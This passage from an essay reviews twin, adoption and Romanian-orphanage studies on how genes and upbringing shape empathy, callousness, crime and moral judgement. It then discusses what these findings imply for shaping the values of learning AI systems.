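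The researchers had chosen children for their extreme scores, so they measured how far the other twin's score fell back towards the average. In an invented example, the selected children average 2 standard deviations above the mean, their identical twins 1.4 and their fraternal twins 0.8. The identical twins are then 70 percent as extreme as the selected children, and the fraternal twins 40 percent. Doubling the difference, as in the formula for $A$, gives a heritability of 60 percent. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* reports an actual heritability of 67 percent.

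Viding and colleagues then divided children with high levels of antisocial behaviour by whether they were also highly callous. In the callous group, genes had an extremely strong influence on antisocial behaviour and the shared environment had no detectable effect. In the other group, both had a moderate influence. This suggests that children with ordinary feelings for others may lie and fight because of what goes on at home, whereas callous children may do so in almost any home. View one would predict something like this, since it holds that upbringing works only on children equipped to respond to it. But the groups contained only 187 and 177 twin pairs, too few to rule out a modest effect of the home on the callous children.

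Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed 8,958 pairs from the same twin project, using mothers' ratings at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16. Genes accounted for 76.5 percent of the differences between children in callousness at age 7, but 43.6 percent of the differences in how their callousness changed after that.

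The two studies drew on the same pool of families, so they don't independently confirm each other. But they used different raters, which is reassuring because a mother who expects her identical twins to be alike might rate them as more similar than they are.

According to *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, research on adolescents and adults has found moderate to high heritability and little or no influence of shared environment, but the few studies of children aged 12 or under have produced more varied results. In one of these, Bezdjian and colleagues found that genes accounted for 64 percent of the differences in callous and manipulative traits among boys aged 9 and 10, and 49 percent among girls of the same age. The five-year-old twins showed both genetic and shared environmental influences. If the home matters most in the early years, as it seemed to for the toddlers'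 empathy, studies that begin at school age will miss much of its effect.

Parents can still influence callousness in ways that twin studies count as $E$, for instance by being harsher with one twin than with the other. One study compared identical twins whose parents treated them differently and found little evidence that harsher treatment produced more callousness. Warmth may matter more, and adoption studies provide the best test of its effect.

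The Early Growth and Development Study followed 561 adopted children, their adoptive parents and most of their biological mothers. Half the children had moved to their adoptive families within two days of birth and all within about three months, so the biological mothers had almost no chance to influence them through parenting. The mothers reported their own antisocial behaviour, and the researchers counted the ten most serious kinds. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers filmed many of the adoptive mothers tidying up toys with their child for three minutes, and measured how often they said things like "good job". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers rated the children's callous behaviour, such as a lack of guilt.

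Adopted children whose biological mothers had a more serious antisocial history were somewhat more callous. A mother who scored one standard deviation higher tended to have a child who scored 0.16 standard deviations higher. The mother's history did not predict whether the child was defiant or inattentive. Children whose adoptive mothers praised them more were less callous, with a standardised effect of −0.19. This effect remained the same after adjusting for the child's callousness at 18 months, which matters because a difficult toddler may get less praise.

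The two influences also interacted. The effect of the biological mother's history was 0.24 among children who received little praise and 0.01 among those who received a lot, so warm parenting seemed to offset almost all of the inherited risk.

This is encouraging but should not carry too much weight. An effect of 0.19 corresponds to less than 4 percent of the variation in callousness. Only the first 334 families to join had a score for praise, and it was based on three minutes of film. The mothers who gave the praise also rated the children. Few of the children had serious problems at 27 months, and the adoptive families were unusually well off. An earlier analysis found that callous behaviour at this age predicted teachers' reports of antisocial behaviour at seven, so the ratings capture something that lasts. But the study can't show that praise at 18 months would prevent adult psychopathy.

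A companion analysis, *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016), suggests what these children inherit. Fearless biological mothers tended to have children who were fearless early on and callous later. Biological mothers who showed little warmth towards others also tended to have more callous children. Positive parenting again weakened the link between fearlessness and callousness. Prinz thinks children learn guilt from punishment and the loss of affection, so he would expect a child who neither fears punishment nor much wants affection to have trouble learning it. Byrnes could just as well say that such a child has weaker social drives. On either account, children seem to inherit something more like a set of basic reactions than a moral code.

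### Crime among Swedish adoptees

Sweden's national records of adoptions and criminal convictions make much larger studies possible. Kendler, Larsson Lönn and colleagues (2014), in *A Swedish national adoption study of criminality*, examined 18,070 adoptees born between 1950 and 1991, together with their biological and adoptive relatives. Adoptees with at least one convicted biological parent had 1.5 times the odds of a conviction as other adoptees (95 percent interval 1.4 to 1.6). If 10 percent of other adoptees had a conviction, about 14 percent of those with a convicted biological parent would have one.

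Kendler and colleagues also gave each adoptee a genetic and an environmental risk score. The genetic score was based on crime and alcohol abuse among biological parents and siblings. The environmental score was based on crime in the adoptive family and the adoptive parents' divorce, death or illness. Both scores strongly predicted criminal convictions, and their effects added together, so a troubled adoptive home raised the chance of conviction by a similar amount whatever the child's genetic risk.

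Kendler, Morris and colleagues (2016), in *Criminal offending and the family environment*, then compared siblings from high-risk families, in which at least one biological parent had a conviction, an alcohol problem or a drug problem. In each of 1,176 sets of full siblings, the biological parents had raised at least one child and an adoptive family had raised another. Of the siblings raised at home, 41.0 percent had been convicted of a crime, compared with 26.6 percent of the adopted siblings. The hazard ratio was 0.56 (0.50 to 0.64), so among siblings not yet convicted, those who were adopted were 44 percent less likely to get a first conviction at any given age. In a separate sample of 3,085 sets of half-siblings, the ratio was 0.60.

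Comparisons between adoptive homes support the idea that the home itself reduced the risk. The hazard ratio was 0.53 when neither adoptive parent was high-risk and 0.90 when one was. The interval for the second figure ran from 0.66 to 1.22, so adoption into such a family may have given no protection. Neighbourhood youth crime explained little of the benefit, since adjusting for it only raised the ratio from 0.57 to 0.62.

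Adoption also helped most where the inherited risk was greatest. The ratio was 0.63 for full siblings with one high-risk biological parent and 0.43 for those with two. This resembles the result for praise in toddlers, but fits less well with the 2014 finding that the two kinds of risk add up. The analyses used different groups and measures of risk, and a better home can prevent more convictions among children who would otherwise have had more. Children of two high-risk parents would also have had worse homes if they had stayed with them, so the larger benefit need not mean that their genes made them more responsive to good parenting.

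*Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat smaller effect. The study included 4,254 full siblings who had at least one biological parent with a record of psychiatric illness, attempted or completed suicide, or crime. Among those who moved to an adoptive family before age 10, 26.1 percent were later convicted of a violent or property crime, compared with 34.0 percent of those who stayed (hazard ratio 0.66, 0.60 to 0.74). The benefit seemed to extend to the next generation, as the adopted siblings' children had a lower risk of conviction than their cousins (ratio 0.85).

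A sibling comparison can be biased if the children parents give up for adoption already differ from the ones they keep. Liao and colleagues checked this by looking at firstborn children of mothers under 21, whose adoption probably had more to do with the mother's circumstances than with the child, and found similar results. Among full siblings, later-born children were more likely to be adopted, while among half-siblings, earlier-born children were, but adoption was associated with fewer convictions in both groups. Both sibling studies used Swedish registers and covered many of the same birth years, so they probably include some of the same people, and the newer study is only partly independent of the older one.

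More importantly, criminal convictions may not reveal much about moral character. The adoptive parents in the 2026 study were far less likely to have needed welfare payments, and their adopted children were more likely to attend university than the siblings left behind (26.0 percent versus 15.2 percent). A person with a degree and a steady income has less reason to steal, whether or not they care about the owner. The Swedish studies are therefore strong evidence that a home can change how people behave, but much weaker evidence that it changes how much they care about others.

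### Moral judgement

Genes also seem to affect which moral principles people endorse, though the evidence for this is thinner. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research by Timothy Bates in which 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia completed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right action is whichever produces the most well-being overall, and the scale measures two parts of it. Impartial beneficence is the belief that people should promote everyone's well-being without favouring any person or group. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm or coerce someone for the greater good.

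Heritability was 58 percent for impartial beneficence (a leaning towards helping everyone equally), 42 percent for instrumental harm (a willingness to hurt a few people to benefit many) and 52 percent for the whole scale. Growing up in the same home made little difference. The genetic influences on the two parts were largely separate, so people who inherit one tendency are not especially likely to inherit the other.

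Genes probably affect broad dispositions, such as how much a person feels for strangers or how strongly they recoil from hurting someone, rather than encoding a moral theory that philosophers worked out in the eighteenth century. These dispositions would then make some of the moral principles in a person's culture more appealing than others. The separation between the two parts fits this explanation, because a single inherited taste for utilitarian reasoning should have influenced both.

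The result may also depend on the questionnaire. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* reports that the only earlier direct test found little genetic influence on moral judgements. That test used measures associated with Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgement to a handful of basic intuitive concerns. People can also agree with a principle on a questionnaire without acting on it, so a high score for impartial beneficence doesn't show that someone would give up anything for a stranger.

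The table gives the main estimates for each trait. The percentages are shares of the differences between people, while the effects and ratios compare people with different parents or homes, so the two kinds of figure are not on the same scale.

| Trait | Design | Sample | Main estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy | Pooled twin studies | 13 studies | Genes 48.3% |
| Cognitive empathy | Pooled twin studies | 15 studies | Genes 26.9%; shared environment 11.9% on performance tests |
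| Callous-unemotional traits, extreme scores at age 7 | Twins | 459 pairs | Genes 67% |
| Callous-unemotional traits, ages 7 to 16 | Twins | 8,958 pairs | Genes 76.5% of starting level, 43.6% of later change |
| Callous behaviour at 27 months | Adoption | 561 children | Biological mother's antisocial history +0.16; adoptive mother's praise −0.19 |
| Criminal conviction | Adoption | 18,070 adoptees | Odds ratio 1.5 with a convicted biological parent |
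| Criminal conviction | Siblings raised apart | 1,176 sets of full siblings | 26.6% if adopted, 41.0% if not; hazard ratio 0.56 |
| Violent or property conviction | Siblings raised apart | 4,254 full siblings | 26.1% if adopted, 34.0% if not; hazard ratio 0.66 |
| Utilitarian moral judgement | Twins | 1,066 twins | Genes 58% for impartial beneficence, 42% for instrumental harm |

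## What heritability does and does not show about innate values

In the pooled twin studies, genes accounted for about half of the differences between people in affective empathy. As an invented population can show, that figure could arise whether empathy is wholly innate or almost wholly learned, so it does not mean that empathy is about half innate.

### A sympathy circuit that everyone shares

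Suppose that everyone is born with the same sympathy circuit, and that nobody could feel any sympathy without it, however well their parents raised them. How much sympathy each person ends up with depends on experience. On a perfect test, scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so the variance is 100. Everyone has the same genes for the circuit, so genes contribute nothing to that variance:

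$$h^2 = \frac{V_G}{V_P} = \frac{0}{100} = 0.$$

Without the circuit, everyone in this population would score 0 on sympathy. Yet identical twins would be no more alike in sympathy than fraternal twins, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that sympathy comes entirely from experience.

Now suppose that 1 percent of people have a mutation that stops the circuit from forming, so they all score 0. The difference between them and everyone else adds $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 50^2 = 24.75$ to the variance, while experience contributes $0.99 \times 100 = 99$. The heritability becomes

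$$h^2 = \frac{24.75}{24.75 + 99} = 0.20.$$

Heritability has risen from zero to 20 percent, although the circuit works as before and 99 percent of people still have it. If people's experiences then became more alike, so that the standard deviation among those with the circuit fell from 10 to 5, heritability would rise to 50 percent without any change in anyone's genes.

Heritability figures can omit the effect of upbringing in the same way. Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* gives the example of language. Children need to grow up in a family of some kind to learn to speak, but every twin in the studies had one, so having a family can't explain any of the differences between them. Children might likewise need care to develop sympathy, even if it makes little difference which ordinary family provides it.

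A trait can also be heritable without any genes dedicated to it. Divorce, for example, is heritable. Byrnes suggests in *Heritability: Five Battles* (2025) that genes influence divorce through things like personality and looks, and that their effect depends heavily on a culture's norms about marriage.

Genes can even affect how a person behaves by causing others to treat that person cruelly. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, whose book Byrnes was discussing, borrows an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks. In an imaginary society that despises red-haired children, families neglect them and schools discriminate against them. This lowers their IQ scores, so the genes for red hair look like genes for low IQ. If the same treatment made the children callous, callousness would be heritable in that society too.

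### Miller's critique of shard theory

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used the heritability of values to criticise shard theory in 2022. He took Pope and Turner to be saying that people inherit a few crude rewards, presumably the same ones in everybody, and learn all their other values. He objected that twin studies have shown many values to be heritable. He also thought their theory implied that genes should matter less as people accumulate experience, whereas the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age. He added that genes influence the structure of the whole brain, not just the evolutionarily older regions where the theory puts the rewards.

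Turner had already answered a similar objection from a reader. He expected mathematical skill to be heritable, but he doubted that genes hard-code it, since our ancestors had little use for it and genes can't easily access learned concepts. Genes might instead make learning more or less effective in a brain region that usually ends up doing mathematics. They could influence values in much the same way.

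Pope rejected the assumption that everyone has the same rewards. He argued that breeders could domesticate foxes only because foxes already differed genetically in their reward circuits, and he expected humans to differ as well. He also said that innate rewards keep acting throughout life. A new reinforcement learning agent behaves at random, whatever its reward function, and its behaviour comes to reflect that function only as training proceeds. Pope would therefore expect heritability to rise with age.

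Byrnes agreed, and gave the example of a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. If she never hears those ideas during a sheltered childhood, she won't be an authoritarian child. By adulthood she will probably have come across them and found that she likes them. But Byrnes objected to the word "crude". He guessed that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the innate rewards, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants.

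Miller's evidence rules out a theory in which people have identical innate rewards and learning abilities and differ only in their experience. Pope and Turner don't hold that theory, though Pope conceded that they should have made this clearer. The evidence doesn't count against the theory they do hold, shard theory, because both sides expect values to be heritable. Miller expects this because evolved adaptations vary from person to person, and Pope because reward circuits do. Pope said that shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability, although it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Miller's figures therefore can't support the theory either.

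Heritability also can't show how complex the innate rewards are, which is what views one and two disagree about. If some people inherit a stronger liking for smiles and become more sociable as a result, sociability will be heritable whether that liking is one of five innate rewards or one of five hundred.

Miller's better argument doesn't depend on heritability. Natural selection keeps whatever genetic variants work. It built the spine and the retina without any mechanism for inspecting the finished organ, so he saw no reason why it couldn't have built specific values. Pope replied that he and Turner were asking how a fixed circuit could interact with concepts whose location the genes can't specify, not denying that such adaptations exist. Byrnes's learned predictors are one possible answer, but twin studies can't show whether it is correct.

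### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers also disagree about how heritable these traits are. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vukasović and Bratko, which covered more than 100,000 people and estimated the heritability of personality at about 40 percent. The estimate was about 47 percent in twin studies alone and about 22 percent in family and adoption studies.

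Estimates from DNA are lower still. Common genetic variants, places in the genome where many people differ, account for about 18% of the variation in the Big Five personality traits, a standard set that includes agreeableness and neuroticism. They account for about 11% of the variation in scores on an empathy questionnaire that 46,861 people completed. Geneticists call the gap between these estimates and the higher ones from twin studies "missing heritability".

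#### Do identical twins have more similar environments?

Suppose that the critics are right to doubt the twin method's assumption of equally similar treatment, and that more similar treatment adds $\delta$ to the correlation between identical twins. Doubling the gap between identical and fraternal twins then gives

$$2\left[(A + C + \delta) - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A + C\right)\right] = A + 2\delta.$$

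The error counts twice, so a $\delta$ of 0.125 would be enough to turn a true heritability of 0.22 into an estimate of 0.47.

In *Missing Heritability* (2025), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that the real error is much smaller. Some parents are wrong about whether their twins are identical. If parental treatment made identical twins more alike, these twins' similarity should follow what their parents believe, but it follows their actual type. Alexander reports that parental treatment explains less than 1 percent of the extra similarity between identical twins, and that sharing a placenta adds at most about 3 percent to heritability estimates. People also tend to marry people like themselves, which makes fraternal twins genetically more alike than the method assumes and lowers the estimates.

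Byrnes points out that treating identical twins more similarly than fraternal twins doesn't always violate the equal-environments assumption. If identical twins are both strong-willed, their parents may be strict with both of them, and any effect of that strictness counts as genetic because the twins' own temperament prompted it. This is correct by definition, but it means that a high heritability can include a lot of parenting. Turkheimer considers the assumption reasonable but takes the doubts about it as a reason not to worry about the second decimal place of a heritability estimate.

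#### Do genes act in combination?

The standard method also assumes that genetic effects add up. Byrnes thinks this is roughly true of height but not of personality. He gives the example of sports injuries, which might be common only in people who both like thrills and have weak bones. Similarly, he suspects the diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder covers two rather different groups, people with an anger problem and people who are hard to arouse.

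Identical twins share every combination of genes, but fraternal twins share only about a quarter of the pairs. Let $I$ be the share of the variation that comes from pairs of genes acting together, and suppose that homes make no difference. Then

$$r_{MZ} = A + I, \qquad r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{4}I,$$

and the usual twin formula gives $A + 1\tfrac{1}{2}I$. Parents and children also share half their genes and a quarter of the pairs, so an estimate that doubles their correlation gives $A + \tfrac{1}{2}I$. If these two results are 0.47 and 0.22, then $I$ is 0.25 and $A$ is about 0.1, which is close to what common variants explain in the empathy questionnaire. Combinations of genes could therefore account for the whole gap without any flaw in the twin data.

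Some real data show this pattern. In one large study of neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low, identical twins correlated at 0.42 to 0.49, ordinary siblings at only 0.07 to 0.14, and parents and children at 0.12 to 0.19.

But geneticists have had little success finding the combinations. Byrnes replies that they shouldn't expect to, because if 1,000 variants affect thrill-seeking and another 1,000 affect bone strength, there are a million pairs, each with an effect far too small to detect.

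Sasha Gusev, a molecular geneticist, is not persuaded. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* (2025) compares two newer methods of estimating heritability. One relies on some siblings happening to share more of their genes than others, and its estimates include the effects of combinations of genes. The other uses the parents' DNA to isolate the random part of what each child inherits, and its estimates mostly exclude those effects. Both methods gave an average of about 30 percent across many traits, so Gusev concludes that combinations matter little. However, the two sets of traits mostly didn't overlap, and the sibling study included no cognitive or behavioural ones. The sibling method did give higher figures for body mass index, which depends partly on appetite and self-control, and Gusev accepts that this points to interactions. Byrnes's claim about personality therefore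 remains open.

Gusev makes a different criticism in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, that twin models also count interactions between genes and the shared home as heritability. The adoption study in which praise seemed to offset toddlers' inherited risk of callousness may show such an interaction. A twin study could attribute such a risk to genes even though warmer parenting would have prevented most of it.

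#### Are the missing genes rare?

Until recently, geneticists could also attribute the missing heritability to variants too rare for ordinary genetic tests to include. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (2026), using the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Among people who were not close relatives, they measured how much more similar pairs were in their traits when they shared slightly more DNA. They then compared the resulting heritability estimate with one from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database.

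On average across 34 traits, the genomes accounted for about 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare variants 20. Neuroticism was the closest of these traits to moral character, though not very close. Its estimated heritability was 0.212 from relatives and 0.185 from genomes, a difference well within the margin of error.

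So rare variants don't seem to account for much of the heritability of neuroticism. The estimate from relatives was less than half the usual twin estimate for personality, and almost the same as the older figure from family and adoption studies. The method was designed to separate out non-additive effects, so the gap between its estimate and the twin estimate could still come from combinations of genes, or from a fault in the twin studies.

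| Method | Trait | Share of differences that goes with genes |
|---|---|---|
| Twin studies | Personality | 0.47 |
| Family and adoption studies | Personality | 0.22 |
| Relatives in the UK Biobank | Neuroticism | 0.212 |
| Whole genomes in the UK Biobank | Neuroticism | 0.185 |
| Common variants | Big Five personality traits | 0.18 |
| Common variants | Empathy questionnaire | 0.11 |

Gusev thinks the matter is mostly settled and that twin studies overestimate heritability about twofold because they mistake environmental effects for genetic ones. Alexander disagrees in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* (2025), whose title is a joke about both sides claiming victory. He notes that the new estimates are also well below the twin estimates for traits like white blood cell count, which parents are unlikely to influence by treating their twins alike. Short, unreliable tests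 explain part of the shortfall for some traits, such as intelligence, but nobody has a good explanation for all of it.

Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited* (2025), agrees with Gusev that the twin estimates were almost certainly too high, though he says he never expected heritability to be zero. He objects to the search for a single true figure, because any heritability figure describes a trait in a particular population at a particular time. He also stresses that scientists know next to nothing about how genetic differences affect behaviour. *Personality Genomics* covers the places in the genome that researchers have linked to the Big Five, up to a large consortium's 2025 study, but finding these places doesn't explain how the genes affect a person's character.

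Who is right matters little for the origins of moral concern, because DNA methods, like twin studies, measure differences between people. A geneticist who sequenced everyone in the invented population before the mutation appeared would find no variant associated with sympathy.

### From siblings' homes to an AI's childhood

Some AI safety researchers have drawn a lesson from the other half of this research, the part about homes. Growing up together seems to make siblings only slightly more alike in adult personality. Twin studies alone would be poor evidence for this, because combinations of genes also distort their estimate of the shared environment:

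$$2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ} = C - \tfrac{1}{2}I.$$

If $I$ were 0.25, homes that accounted for an eighth of the differences would appear to have no effect. Adoption studies avoid this problem, but they too usually find that homes have only small effects on adult personality.

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes explains the small effects by continuous learning. He thinks people keep learning much more often than they get stuck with childhood habits, though they do get stuck with regional accents and some phobias. As they change jobs, move house and fall in love, they try other ways of living and settle into those that suit their innate rewards. He also cites how quickly Americans changed their minds about gay marriage. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on twins or adoptees.

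Byrnes applies this to AI in *Two paths forward*, a chapter of his series that he revised in January 2026. Programmers choose the environment in which an AGI first learns, but a brain-like AGI will keep learning once it is out in the world. Its lasting habits will then depend on its reward function and on a world that programmers can't control. As a starting point, he suggests that anyone who wants an AGI to stay aligned with human values for a long time should "mostly forget about the childhood environment".

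The inference applies only to an AI that keeps learning. If developers freeze a model's connection strengths before releasing it, later experience can't overwrite what training put there.

A bigger problem is that the human studies compare ordinary homes, mostly within one society. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a home one standard deviation better than average raises a child's adult sympathy by 0.1 standard deviations. Homes then account for $0.1^2$, or 1 percent, of the variation in sympathy, and a twin study would probably miss the effect. An AI's training could be far stranger than any home. If it were 20 standard deviations worse than average and the effect grew in proportion, sympathy would fall by two standard deviations, enough to put an average person in the bottom 3 percent. Nobody knows whether the effect would grow in proportion, because no child in these studies had an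 upbringing nearly that unusual.

Every child in the studies also had a human body and grew up among people at human speed. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* warns that the same drives might not produce the same behaviour in an AI, which would have neither a human body nor that kind of upbringing. Developers can also do things that parents can't, such as training an AI entirely on text, removing a subject from everything it reads, or having it talk only to copies of itself.

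Developers also have far more control than parents over what a learner finds rewarding. Byrnes attributes parents' weak influence partly to their lack of such control. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts might be rewarded by them 3,000 times a day, while parents offer praise only a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and the child may not even like it. A developer can attach a reward to almost anything the system does. Evidence from human families may therefore be a poor guide to how strongly training can shape an AI, even in the short term. Byrnes could answer that this control is a reason to get the reward function right, and that an AI would still unlearn any lesson its rewards no longer supported.

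Some effects of upbringing do last. According to *Heritability: Five Battles*, growing up together strongly affects people's religion and which political party they identify with, but not how liberal or conservative they are overall. Byrnes thinks childhood sets a default in such cases that many people never have a strong reason to change. Moral character might divide in a similar way, so early training might have a lasting effect on whose rules an AI follows, even if its reward function determined how much it cared about anyone.

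Childhood can also introduce people to options they would never otherwise consider. About one American in 100,000 lives in Churubusco, Indiana, but someone who grew up there is far more likely to live there as an adult. Byrnes doesn't think dishonesty works like this, because by adulthood people have had about 200,000 hours of experience and have all tried lying and found out whether it suits them. One of his readers was less sure that people try everything that matters, and suggested that getting from one set of habits to a very different one could take more than a lifetime. Byrnes has conceded that an AI that became honest early might similarly seldom try lying. Its early training could therefore last, although an AI that thought much faster than a person might try lying before long.

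In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues that nurture matters more than nature for a sufficiently capable AI, which is nearly the opposite of Byrnes's position. But he counts both the training data and the training procedure as nurture, and limits nature to things like transistors, gradient descent and the network's design. If the training procedure includes the reward function, Viteri counts as nurture what Byrnes considers most important and treats as innate, though they still disagree about the data.

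Byrnes largely meets these objections with his own qualifications. He says that the small effects of parenting apply only within the range of common middle-class practices, and that an effect too small to explain much of the variation can still be worth having. A larger change of home can do much more, as it did for the Swedish adoptees, who had far fewer convictions than the siblings left behind. In *Two paths forward* he calls his advice to forget about childhood oversimplified, because people from radically different cultures end up with systematically different ideas of a good and ethical life. With unlimited time they might all drift towards whatever culture suited them best, but an AGI might take irreversible steps long before it had drifted far. Its childhood may also lie well outside the human range, so he concludes that developers should think carefully about it. He cites feral children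 and Romanian orphanages as evidence of what an extreme upbringing can do to a person.

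## Children deprived of early care

Twin and adoption studies mostly compare homes that are good enough, so they can't show what happens to a child who gets very little care. Romania's institutions for abandoned children provide better evidence. In such places, a few staff look after many babies on a fixed routine and seldom bond with any of them. Children who started life there developed some concern for others, but less than usual. This suggests that a human brain needs loving care to develop this concern fully, but can develop some of it with very little.

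### The Bucharest trial

The best evidence comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, the first randomised trial of foster care for children in institutions. *Psychiatric Outcomes in Young Children with a History of Institutionalization* (Bos, Zeanah and colleagues, 2011) describes the design. The researchers screened 187 children under about two and a half in six Bucharest institutions and excluded 51 for medical reasons such as genetic disorders or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. They divided the other 136 into two equal groups by drawing slips of paper from a hat. One group moved to foster families at an average age of 22 months. The other got care as usual, which at first meant staying in the institution. The researchers also recruited Romanian children who had never lived in an institution, for comparison.

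Earlier researchers had compared children who left institutions with children who stayed, but adoptive parents may choose the healthiest or most affectionate babies, who would do better later even if the new home did nothing for them. Assigning children by drawing slips from a hat rules this out. Callousness is highly heritable, but random assignment should also make any genes that contribute to it about equally common in the two groups. A later difference between the groups must therefore come from how the children lived, or from chance. The comparison with children who never entered an institution is not randomized, so selection or inherited differences could affect it.

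The design raised an ethical problem, since psychiatrists had known for decades that institutions harm children. Bos and colleagues defend it on the grounds that Romania had little or no foster care when they began and had banned most international adoption. The study took nothing away from the children who stayed, and it created places in 56 foster families for the others. The researchers also promised that no child they placed would ever go back to an institution, and agreed not to interfere if officials found a family for a child in the care-as-usual group. Officials did this often, and by the time of the 2011 paper only 20 of the 68 children in that group still lived in an institution. This defence seems reasonable to me, but the same trial would be very hard to justify in a country with plenty of foster families.

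By the age of 18, all but 13 of the care-as-usual group had spent some time in family care, and more than half of the foster group had left their original foster families. The trial therefore doesn't compare a childhood spent in a family with one spent in an institution. The researchers still analyse all the children in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, which preserves the benefit of randomisation but probably makes foster care look less effective than it was.

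### Attachment and strangers

Before the move, the researchers watched each child with a familiar adult and a stranger over eight short episodes to see whether the child explored freely while the adult was there and went to the adult for comfort after a separation. Only 19 percent of the institutionalised children were securely attached to their favourite caregiver, while 74 percent of the community children were securely attached to their mothers. Another 13 percent of the institutionalised children showed so little attachment behaviour that the researchers couldn't classify it. The institutionalised children also smiled less and fretted more than the community children when someone played peek-a-boo or put on a puppet show.

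Foster care changed much of this. At 42 months, 49 percent of the foster children were securely attached, compared with 18 percent of the care-as-usual group and 65 percent of the community children. The foster children's signs of emotional withdrawal, such as failing to seek or accept comfort, fell to the level found in the community.

Indiscriminate friendliness, a lack of the usual wariness of strangers, was harder to change. Caregivers' reports showed an advantage for the foster children only at 42 months. When the children were four and a half, a research assistant they had never met came to the door and said he had something to show them. Most of the care-as-usual children left with him, but almost none of the community children did.

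Some accounts of moral learning rely on attachment, though attachment isn't the same as caring about other people. Prinz thinks children learn guilt partly when their parents withdraw affection. A toddler with no particular attachment to anyone has little affection to lose, and so would probably learn less guilt this way.

### Callousness at twelve

Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, tested callousness more directly. They measured callous-unemotional traits in 95 children from the trial and 50 community children who had never lived in an institution, at an average age of about 12.75 years. As a group, the institutionalised children scored significantly higher than the community children.

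The questionnaire has 24 items on such things as guilt and concern for others, each scored from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 72. A total of about 21 or more in a parent's rating counts as raised. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) reports that the institutionalised children averaged above that cut-off. But a history of institutional care did not predict extreme scores, meaning those more than two standard deviations above the sample's average. This isn't very reassuring, because if the scores followed a bell curve, only about three of the 145 children would have had such a score.

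Foster care made a difference, at least for boys. Those assigned to it had significantly lower scores than boys assigned to care as usual.

Humphreys and colleagues call this the first evidence that a psychosocial programme can prevent callous-unemotional traits. Randomisation makes their claim stronger than most in this field, but the sample is small. Forty-one of the original 136 children were missing by this age. If about half of the rest were boys, there were roughly two dozen boys each in foster care and care as usual. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size, and I wouldn't conclude that foster care does nothing for girls.

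The researchers had also observed the children with their caregivers as toddlers. Boys in foster care had caregivers who responded better when the boys were upset, and this responsiveness, unlike the caregivers' warmth, statistically accounted for at least part of the boys' lower callousness. Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath?* presents the result as advice to parents, which goes a little too far. The researchers assigned children to foster care at random, but not to responsive caregivers, and a toddler who is easy to soothe may get better responses.

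Still, comfort might plausibly matter more than general affection. Wright, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous‐unemotional traits*, suggest that a sensitive response to a child's own distress may help the child respond to other people's. Heyes's theory could explain how this happens, since a caregiver who mirrors a crying baby's expression lets the baby connect that expression with what it feels. Byrnes could explain the same finding differently. If people who bring good things come to count as friends, a child whom nobody comforts may never learn to treat people as friends, which would leave its sympathy circuit with little to respond to.

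This is consistent with the adoption study that linked praise to less callousness in toddlers. The toddlers in that study were tidying up toys, and children rarely need comforting while they do that, so praise and comfort may both help.

### Children who left Romania

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania before the age of three and a half. It compared them with 52 children born and adopted within the UK, who were adopted before six months of age and had not suffered early deprivation. The study was not randomised, but the Romanian adoptees moved at very different ages from extreme deprivation to homes that British officials had vetted. About a third arrived in their first six months and another third after their second birthday. Most had lived in institutions, though 21 came from families.

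Such a study can't separate the effects of deprivation from those of other factors that accompanied it. King's College London notes that the researchers couldn't account for risks before birth, such as a mother's smoking or substance abuse. They argued that these risks were unlikely to differ much between children who had spent a long time in institutions and those who had spent a short time there. They also couldn't tell whether deprivation does more harm at one age than another, because the children entered at different ages and stayed for different lengths of time.

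*Adolescent callous-unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees* (Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter, 2012) reports callousness ratings collected shortly after the adoptees turned 15. Parents rated 135 of the adolescents, and 117 adolescents rated themselves. The researchers defined "high" callousness as the top fifth of the sample, so the share rated "high" doesn't indicate how common callousness was, but the averages are informative.

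| | Lower four fifths | Top fifth | Everyone | Score that counts as raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' ratings | 21.0 | 46.7 | 26.1 | 21 |
| Adolescents' own ratings | 17.4 | 30.9 | 20.4 | 24 |

The lower four fifths averaged almost exactly 21, the cut-off for a raised score, in their parents' ratings. If about half of them scored above it, that group made up some 40 percent of the sample, and adding the top fifth brings the share with raised scores to about 60 percent. A bell curve with the average and spread of the adolescents' own ratings would put only about 30 percent above the cut-off. The parents might see coldness that their children don't notice in themselves. They might also see an awkward or reserved teenager as uncaring.

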